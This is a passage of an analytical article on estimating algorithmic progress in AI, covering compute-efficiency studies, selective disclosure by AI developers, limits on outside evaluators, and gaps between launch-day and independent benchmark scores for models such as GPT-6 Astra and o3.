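Y is the year a model came out, and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants g and h set how quickly better methods shrink the two parts of the loss. Most versions omit the floor, E, because the data were too poor to estimate it. Better methods make a later model behave as if it had more parameters and data than it has. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two rates add. To illustrate with invented numbers, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

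The actual fit to 231 models from 2012 to 2023 also gave a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, or about 22,000 times over the period, and growth in compute contributed more.

This formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that laboratories choose their compute partly by how good their methods are. If those with the best methods also train the largest models, the formula attributes some of the gains from methods to compute, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If those laboratories train unusually small models, the estimate is too high. In a simulation, Whitfill got errors of up to a factor of four in either direction, and found weak evidence that the published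 figure was nine times too high.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, relaxed the assumption by estimating a separate efficiency for each developer. They used the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Methods common to the whole field improved 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or three- to fourfold a year. But even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, so a single trend is a poor guide to any one model's efficiency.

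The same study attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. That share depends on an uncertain estimate of how much compute grew. The study estimates that frontier compute grew nearly 5,000 times from Meta's Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the latest frontier model in the data, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's compute. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on about 2 trillion tokens, which took roughly 8×10^23 operations, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4×10^27. OpenAI's tenfold increase in compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 implies about a twentieth of that. If compute grew less than the study assumes, better methods must account for more of the gain.

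### Switching innovations off

Experiments avoid the problem of selection because the researchers decide how much compute each model gets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small models, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than half the compute. All of them together gave only a 7.9-fold gain, even including the biggest change of the period, from the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, the architecture of today's language models. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the components' gains partly overlap.

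Much of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. A transformer's loss falls faster with compute than an LSTM's, so its advantage grows with the size of the run. That advantage is about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. Extrapolated to 2023 levels, switching from an LSTM to an early transformer gives a 352-fold gain. The other scale-dependent change, DeepMind's 2022 rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, adds a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels. All remaining changes add a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

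This makes "the rate of algorithmic progress" hard to define. A laboratory that adopted the transformer in 2017 and afterwards only trained bigger ones would seem to find better methods every year, because each new model would beat an LSTM of the same compute by a wider margin. Gundlach and colleagues show this effect for mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. At a small scale of 10^16 operations, a decade of better methods may be equivalent to only 20 times more compute, which is less than the gain from hardware over a similar period.

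The extrapolation is long, though. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM runs all used fewer than 10^17 operations, while the conclusion is about runs about 100,000 times larger. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the gap between the scaling exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured. But the experiments did not vary the data, include post-training, or cover innovations after 2023.

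Patel and Han did vary the data. They paired public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 operations. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Moving from the oldest pair to the newest cut it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. This is again well short of 44-fold, the product of the separate gains.

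### Tracking the compute behind a fixed score

A third approach starts from what finished models can do. In their 2025 paper on the index behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues wrote capability as

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Llama models, in each of which Meta had trained several sizes with one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b then rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times a year.

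Because k is in the exponent, small differences in k change the estimate a lot. Llama 2 alone gives 4 times a year, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the intervals together run from 1 to 50. Nobody knows why the Llama 3.1 models gained so little from extra compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used METR's time horizon instead of an index in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and got about 3.5 times a year.

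Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated progress without the formula. For each of a series of scores on a common index, Scher found the smallest training run that had reached it by each date and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median across scores was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was 57. Estimates for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000, which one commenter called a sign that the method was unreliable. Scher's overall guess was 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

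Scher explicitly measures how quickly others can match a known result with less compute. Forecasting a timeline requires knowing how much further the best laboratory could get with the same compute. Followers have an advantage because they know the result is possible and can often train on the leader's output.

Sometimes two models happen to have used similar compute. For example, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much as GPT-3 but does far better on a standard knowledge test. Epoch AI estimates the gain from better methods at 2 to 5 times a year. But gpt-oss-20b may have learned from a larger model, which would make that gain look bigger than it was.

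### A public speed record

In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. METR studied the speedrun's history in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

That works out to a 6.5-fold speedup per year, but it isn't comparable with the other estimates. The early records mostly brought in known techniques, and imported ideas account for a factor of 6.7 in the 31-fold speedup, against 1.6 for ideas invented in the contest. Measuring by time also counts gains from code that keeps the chips busier without reducing the number of operations. METR cites two analyses that count operations and start from the original 2019 GPT-2, and both find gains of only 1.6 to 1.7 times a year.

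The record also leaves out every idea that failed, which makes progress look easier than it was but doesn't distort the speedup itself. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, METR later estimated that each 1% speedup took roughly 16 hours of human labour, and contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. The other weakness is that the model has only 124 million parameters, though some ideas do transfer to larger models. Muon, an optimiser invented for the speedrun, was later used to train the large Chinese model Kimi K2.

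### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, tiny models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| Analyses cited by METR | Operations to reach GPT-2's loss, since 2019 | 1.6–1.7× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss against an LSTM, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss, pretraining only, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
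| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Time horizon | 3.5× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Knowledge exam, methods shared by the field | 3–4× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Capability index, without distilled models | 6× |
| Scher | Cheapest model to match an earlier score | 16–57× |

The lowest figures come from the smallest models, as one would expect if the most valuable innovations help most at large scale. The studies of finished models give higher figures, partly because they include some post-training. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from about ten times the pretraining compute, a gain that studies of loss can't measure. Scher's figures are highest because they also include distillation and any tuning later developers did for the tests.

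Epoch AI's best guess is that better methods make training 10 times more efficient each year, counting all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The same article gives a good reason to be uneasy about that figure. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate their methods should differ a millionfold in efficiency, yet their architectures are quite similar. For pretraining alone, about 3 times a year is a sensible central estimate. Using a figure near 10 means assuming that much of the gain came from data and post-training.

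### Data, distillation and experiments

Researchers usually attribute any improvement that compute doesn't explain to algorithmic progress, so that category includes better data. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* relays an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that better data accounts for most of this progress. Patel and Han's 12-fold and 3.7-fold gains support this claim for small models. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well.

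If Millidge is right, some of the progress that seems to come from better methods comes from spending on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. Data purchases can grow only as fast as budgets do, and developers can't keep improving their data forever by filtering the same web pages. However, Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could test ways of choosing data by trial and error.

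Distillation makes a small model look more efficient than it is when the compute used to train the large model isn't counted. Suppose a laboratory uses 10^26 operations to train a large model and then 10^25 to distill it into a small one that performs as well. The small model looks ten times as efficient, though the two together took 1.1×10^26 operations. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of the performance of BERT, an older language model, with 3% of its training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation also explains most of the fall in the cost of running models. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, gives a counterexample for training efficiency, which rose more than tenfold in open models on a common-sense test without distillation or synthetic data.

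The deepest problem in separating the two effects is that researchers need compute to find out which ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory with more chips can therefore find better methods as well as train larger models.

Researchers disagree about how tightly compute limits the discovery of better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that used significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. About half of the 36 would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips, which suggests that a shortage of compute would slow research without stopping it. But the list contains only innovations that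 two successful models adopted, and the half that needed little compute may not include the valuable ones. For example, the transformer's full advantage appears only in large runs.

Better methods can also increase the amount of compute a laboratory can use. Patel and Han think the main value of research on model design was to keep large runs from failing, through better numerical stability and use of memory. Every technique described here for separating the two effects would count the benefit of such work as an effect of compute.

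### When the compute is unknown

Outsiders estimate undisclosed training compute from three main clues. The most direct is hardware. The compute used in a run equals the number of chips multiplied by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3×10^26 operations. Construction and supply deals often reveal the number of chips, but outsiders seldom know what share of them went to one run. *Over eight months of progress in two* used Anthropic's total supply of compute to guess that Claude Mythos took about 10^27 operations. The same guess would have been more than ten times too high for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which used less than 10^26.

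Price is a clue to size, because a model with more parameters costs more to run. Todd infers in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos may be about five times larger because its price is about five times higher. Even if that is right, its training compute would be five times higher if it was trained on the same amount of text, but 25 times higher if the text grew in proportion. The price also includes a profit margin that the company can change at will. Slow output also suggests a large model, because the chips have to read the active parameters from memory to write each token, but it can also result from serving many customers on each chip.

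A rough bound on training compute can be enough to separate its effect from that of better methods, even without exact figures. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With the paper's average k, this gain of 0.56 corresponds to e^(0.56/0.168), or about 28 times the effective compute. The other Llama-based values of k give roughly 16 to 100 times. Since physical training compute did not rise, the whole gain came from other sources, mostly reasoning training and the longer answers that came with it.

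A forecast depends more on whether methods would keep improving if compute grew more slowly than on whether they improve 3x or 10x a year. Suppose compute growth slowed from 4x a year to 2x, and a milestone was four years away at the old pace. If progress is measured by the logarithm of effective compute, the wait would change as follows.

| Assumption about methods | New pace, as a share of the old | Wait for the milestone |
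|---|---|---|
| 10× a year, whatever happens to compute | 81% | 4.9 years |
| 3× a year, whatever happens to compute | 72% | 5.5 years |
| Progress in methods slows in step with compute | 50% | 8 years |

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model is of the last kind, in which halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. Gundlach and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Barnett's catalogue and the possibility that AI will do more of the research are reasons to think the true figure is above 50%.

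## What laboratories disclose and what they withhold

The leading developers rarely publish training compute, so outsiders have to guess at it. Developers also decide which models to release, which scores to publish with them and what outside evaluators may disclose. Forecasters therefore see only a non-random sample of the results. Some of the resulting errors make progress look faster than it is and others make it look slower, so no single discount corrects for all of them.

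| Practice | What a forecaster misses | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Developers shelve, shrink or rename failed runs | Disappointments, and the compute spent on them | Progress looks smoother and cheaper |
| Developers pick benchmarks or model variants after seeing the scores | Weak scores | Gains look larger |
| Developers keep their strongest models internal | The latest advances | The public frontier lags behind the real one |
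| Employees leak what alarms or disappoints them | Ordinary results | Slowdowns and leaps both look bigger |
| Developers court investors | Weaknesses | Progress looks faster |
| Developers face safety thresholds or regulation | Abilities that would bring new obligations | Progress looks slower |

### Failed runs

OpenAI released Orion under the more modest name GPT-4.5, while Anthropic held back Claude 3.5 Opus and Meta held back Behemoth. A chart of released models would show Orion as a half-step upgrade and leave out the other two.

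A chart of released models leaves out failed runs. This doesn't necessarily make the average pace look too fast, because the months a laboratory loses on a failed run still pass on the calendar. But the chart also omits the compute those runs used and the variation in how runs turn out. Suppose a laboratory makes four runs in two years, each with the same amount of compute, and releases models from two of them. Anyone who divides its progress by the compute behind those two models will overestimate the returns by a factor of two. They will also expect every run to succeed, and so put too narrow a range around the date of the next model.

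An unreleased model isn't always a failure, though. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily in August for coding, agentic work and generating data. It was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it never intends to release. An outsider who knew only that Anthropic was shelving a strong new model could easily have assumed it had failed like Orion.

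### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that scores models using votes from people who compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many variants of a model in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before the release of Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's separate vision leaderboard.

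To see what this does to a score, suppose that all 27 variants are equally good. Each measured score is then the true score plus a random error, because only a limited number of people vote. Measure the errors in standard deviations and assume they follow a normal distribution. If Φ(x) is the chance that one error is below x, the chance that all 27 are below x is Φ(x)²⁷. That comes to 15% for x = 1.5 and 54% for x = 2, so the highest error is usually somewhere around 2. Its exact expected value, with φ as the normal density, is

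27 × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ 2.0

A company that publishes the best of 27 equally good variants should therefore expect a score two standard deviations too high. The bias is 0.56 standard deviations with two variants, 0.85 with three, 1.5 with ten and 2.2 with 43, so most of it comes from the first few. Singh and colleagues suggest limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time, and want the site to publish every score. The limit alone would still leave a fair amount of bias.

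The team tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with an interval of roughly 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equal variants would score about 22 points too high. On the usual chess-style scale, a 22-point lead means voters prefer a model 53% of the time instead of 50%. That is a tiny difference in quality, but four other models scored in the 17-point gap between the identical copies, so 22 points can move a model up several places in the ranking.

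Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality also varied with a standard deviation of 11 points, the highest-scoring of 27 variants would score about 31 points above the average, and about half of that lead would disappear in a new round of voting.

Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of Meta's private variants, so they couldn't calculate how much Meta gained. Most of the team worked at Cohere, a competitor on the same leaderboard, which is a reason to check their account of how the site treated different companies, but the statistical bias doesn't depend on who reports it.

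Private testing also lets a company collect more of Arena's prompts to train on. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. A forecaster who saw only the win rate would think the model had become much more capable.

The same selection happens when a developer chooses benchmarks after seeing the results. Suppose a new model truly gains 5 points on each of ten benchmarks, measured with a random error of 4 points, and the developer reports the five largest gains. Those five will average about 8 points, even if the developer only wanted to show the model's strengths. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies report plenty of evaluations but often explain little about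 how they ran them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests.

### The gap between internal and public models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Two months later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards, for general use. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September it said that it would release the model broadly soon, but would initially give only trusted testers access to the strongest of those abilities.

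By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article cites more than two dozen sources who say that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back.

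Mathematics provides the strongest public evidence of the gap between released and unreleased models, because anyone can check a proof without access to the model behind it. Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude for the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results. But a proof doesn't show how much of the success came from a better model and how much from long guidance or an unusually large amount of compute.

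On Anthropic's own index, the internal model that Lifland highlighted leads Fable 5.2 by 6.9 points, or about three months of progress at the recent pace. By that measure, "far more powerful" describes a fairly modest lead. The true lead could be longer if Anthropic left out a stronger model, or if the index doesn't measure what makes the new models alarming.

A constant lag between internal and public models delays the public trend without changing its slope, but a changing lag distorts the slope. Suppose a laboratory's internal models gain 28 points a year, and over one year the lag grows from three months to six. The public models then gain only nine months' worth of progress, or 21 points. If the lag shrinks back to three months over the next year, they gain fifteen months' worth, or 35 points. Outsiders would report a slowdown followed by a sharp acceleration, even though the laboratory's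 internal progress was steady throughout.

METR could reduce this problem at Anthropic because it had scores for unreleased models. According to Brinsa, it dated those models by the day most employees got access.

### Leaks

Employees rarely contact a reporter to describe a training run that went as expected. The leaks of late 2024 were about a slowdown, and those of late 2026 are about models too powerful to release. Both sets of sources may have told the truth about what they saw, but the leaks give a distorted picture because they leave out the many uneventful months.

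Mills's story is unlikely to be invented, because it had two dozen sources, but they are not a random sample of staff. Some told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. The sources' descriptions of the models also included no scores. A forecaster should give more weight to the parts that other evidence supports, such as the proofs, than to words like "shocked".

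Companies also give news directly to chosen outlets. OpenAI told Axios first that it was slowing Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Such disclosures usually rest on better information than anonymous leaks, but the company chooses the timing and emphasis.

### Investors, regulators and rivals

Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how, before their share offerings, OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk. The same ability can attract investors and worry governments.

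In August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets doubled progress as the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress".

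In a securities filing at the start of November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra read METR's findings that week as evidence that it already had. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Much of the apparent progress in Anthropic's statements, from below the threshold in August to above it in November, was a change in how the company judged and described its position.

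Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, so a plain statement of fact in a filing is stronger evidence than the same statement in an interview. Warnings about risk are weaker evidence, because lawyers include risks that may never happen.

Competition mostly leads companies to disclose less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company considers commercially sensitive. A laboratory with an unusually efficient method has a strong reason to hide it, so outsiders are likely to learn about the best methods late.

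### What evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators can see some of this information, but the company usually controls what they repeat. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic redacted nothing. For the assessment of research speed, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. This time Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

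The amount of redaction is a poor measure of secrecy because it depends partly on how much a team was shown. Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, so there was less to remove, whereas the other team had seen unreleased scores and training metrics. A closer arrangement announced in October gives METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports under this arrangement, but it can require narrow redactions.

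When the evidence is missing, readers have to decide how far to trust the evaluator. One useful sign is whether the evaluator has contradicted the company before. METR (2026) did so in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR criticised the survey's small sample and its framing. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on other evidence, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

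That record makes METR's redacted findings more credible, but outsiders still can't check them. Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards based on opaque judgement. Similarly, two forecasters who disagree about how much AI contributed to Anthropic's acceleration can't settle it by looking at the data.

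Companies can sometimes address a specific doubt without publishing much. Before GPT-5's release, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions from METR, which was evaluating the model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model were not misleading.

### Training compute and data

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about building and deploying their main models. The average score out of 100 rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about in 2025.

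Part of that rise and fall comes from changes in the index. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that in 2025 the researchers changed many indicators and made several harder to satisfy. They also added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. The 18-point fall therefore doesn't mean that companies published a third less.

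Part of the decline in scores occurred because companies disclosed less. AI21 Labs, one of the most transparent companies in the index, reported training compute of 6 × 10²³ operations in 2024 but disclosed no figure in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Companies that offer downloadable models can also score low, as DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic did, however, publish pretraining losses late in the year, though these reveal little about training compute.

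### When silence is informative

A missing number is informative if the developer almost certainly has it, could publish it with little effort and normally does. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a new model did badly on a benchmark its developer has reported at every previous launch. The forecaster also assumes that the developer would omit a bad score 70% of the time and a good one 5% of the time. If the score is missing, the chance that it was bad rises to 86%.

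Now suppose the missing number is training compute, which the developer never publishes. It might stay silent 98% of the time about a very large run and 95% of the time about a smaller one. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance to a very large run should then raise it only to 31%. (All these figures are invented.)

A pause in releases is harder to interpret because it has many possible causes. During a lull in August 2026, Siegler (2026) listed several in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, including fear of what the models could do, an attempt to shut out competitors, a wish to cut spending before going public and a shortage of compute. Any of these could cause a pause even if research had not run out of ideas. The pause did partly involve slower training, since both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing RL to improve safety. But Astra came out in September, and anyone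 who had concluded from the pause that progress had stalled had to change their mind.

When a lab stops disclosing something, what else it stopped disclosing can help show whether it is hiding a bad result or has changed its policy. A lab hiding a bad result usually omits one score from one launch, while a new policy affects a whole category of information, whether the results are good or bad. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing energy use and carbon emissions along with training compute, which looks much more like a change of policy than an attempt to hide one disappointing run.

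## Launch-day scores and later independent tests

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark on which its previous model had scored 7.8%. The same day, the foundation that runs the benchmark published its own results, in which Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test. Launch-day scores are usually the first numbers a forecaster sees, and they are among the few company claims that outsiders can check quickly. In the best-known cases, the outside score was much lower. The gap usually came from how each side ran the test, and sometimes the outside score was the misleading one.

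### Astra's two scores

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap" and said it might eventually count as the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score in its second paragraph. The results table further down compared it with 7.8% for OpenAI's July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5.

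In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so Astra's 62.7% is not the share of games it solved. The ARC Prize foundation ranks models on games it has not published. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation also ranked models on unpublished tasks in earlier versions of the benchmark, to reduce the risk that a model had already learned the test.

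The two scores come from different harnesses, which differ mainly in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before the launch, reports that the standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action and keeps only the moves and brief notes. When the record grows past 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest messages. The model therefore has to work out the game again on every turn, with less and less of its history. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

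ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for Astra with both harnesses on the unpublished games. A commenter in kibae's forum thread *GPT-6 Astra* says OpenAI has estimated Sol's score with the better memory at around 30%, which gives a rough figure for every combination of model and harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory settings | Gain from the harness |
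|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% | about 22 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 points |
| Gain from the model | 55 points | about 70 points | |

OpenAI's launch table compared the top left figure with the bottom right one. The 92-point difference reflects both a better model and a better harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to that comparison and admits that TNW's own launch story repeated it. But the headline overstates the harness's role, since the new model accounts for 55 to 70 of the 92 points, depending on which harness is used to compare the models.

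The 99.9% is also a poor measure of how good Astra is, because it is so close to the maximum. With the better memory, Astra scored at least 96.7% at all six reasoning settings, including the one with no reasoning. With the standard harness, its score fell from 62.7% at the highest setting to 17.5% at the "low" one. Extra reasoning apparently helps a lot when the model keeps losing its place, but very little otherwise. OpenAI's headline figure was the best of the six results. The highest reasoning setting scored 98.6%, the figure in the draft that OpenAI sent to reporters, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026).

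Scores on the standard harness were already rising fast before Astra. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* put the record at 1.5% around the start of June. Opus 5 reached 30.2% with its July release, so Astra roughly doubled the best earlier score. TNW adds that Opus 5, which came out six weeks before Astra, can also clear every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

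ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work. Astra also cost far more than human testers. If the unpublished set still had the 55 games it had in June, Astra's cheaper headline run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13.

### How big was the advance overall?

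The same launch table included a much less impressive result from the Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks and is produced by Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company. Astra scored 61.2, Sol 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. By that measure, OpenAI had gained almost nothing and was still well behind Anthropic.

Six days later, Astra's standing had changed, although the model was the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index on 4 September, in which Astra led Sol by 4 points. Another revision followed within days, and by 9 September Astra scored 53, level with Fable 5.1 and 6 points above Sol.

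Artificial Analysis had been planning a larger update for months and had held back smaller ones to keep the index stable during major launches. It dropped a set of graduate-level science questions because they could no longer separate the top models (Astra scored 96.0% and Sol 94.6%). It also raised the share of the index that depends on private questions or answers from 20% to 45%, to make the index harder to game. However, it removed a test of banking support on which TNW reports that Astra had slipped, and added tests that Astra leads.

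The published weights show how much such choices matter. According to Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.3, a new edition of the programming test Terminal-Bench counts for 10% of the index. Astra beats Sol on it by 19.2 points, which adds 1.9 points to its lead on the index. A new test of business workflows, with a weight of 5%, adds about 0.4 points. Together, the two tests account for more than a third of Astra's lead over Sol. About 2 more points come from a fall in Astra's hallucination rate from 92% to 51% on a test that rewards models for admitting that they don't know. Astra scored about 45 points lower than Sol on a test of economically valuable tasks, which uses a chess-style scale. On the usual version of that scale, judges would prefer Astra's work about 44% of the time.

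In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) of 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Extending that trend from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives 165 for early September 2026, one point below Astra's score. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, since the 90% interval for Sol alone covers almost six points.

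Astra was a very large advance at one kind of task but close to the trend overall. A forecaster would have overestimated the advance by looking only at ARC-AGI-3 and underestimated it by looking only at the Artificial Analysis index on launch day.

### o3, Llama 4 and Mythos

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, on which no earlier model had passed 2%. When the company released o3 the following April, Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested it and got about 10%. The scores differed partly because OpenAI's setup used much more compute per question and Epoch AI had updated the problem set in the meantime. Epoch AI's harness may also have been weaker than OpenAI's.

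The o3 that OpenAI released was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested in December. The December version scored 75.7% on ARC Prize's first, simpler benchmark of visual puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. OpenAI had trained that version on some of the benchmark's public puzzles, which the rules allowed. The released version scored 53% at medium effort.

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath's development and could see most of its problems and solutions, though it had agreed not to train on them. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* recounts the criticism of Epoch AI for disclosing the funding only after the announcement; many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. There is no evidence that the access raised o3's score, but outsiders could not rule it out.

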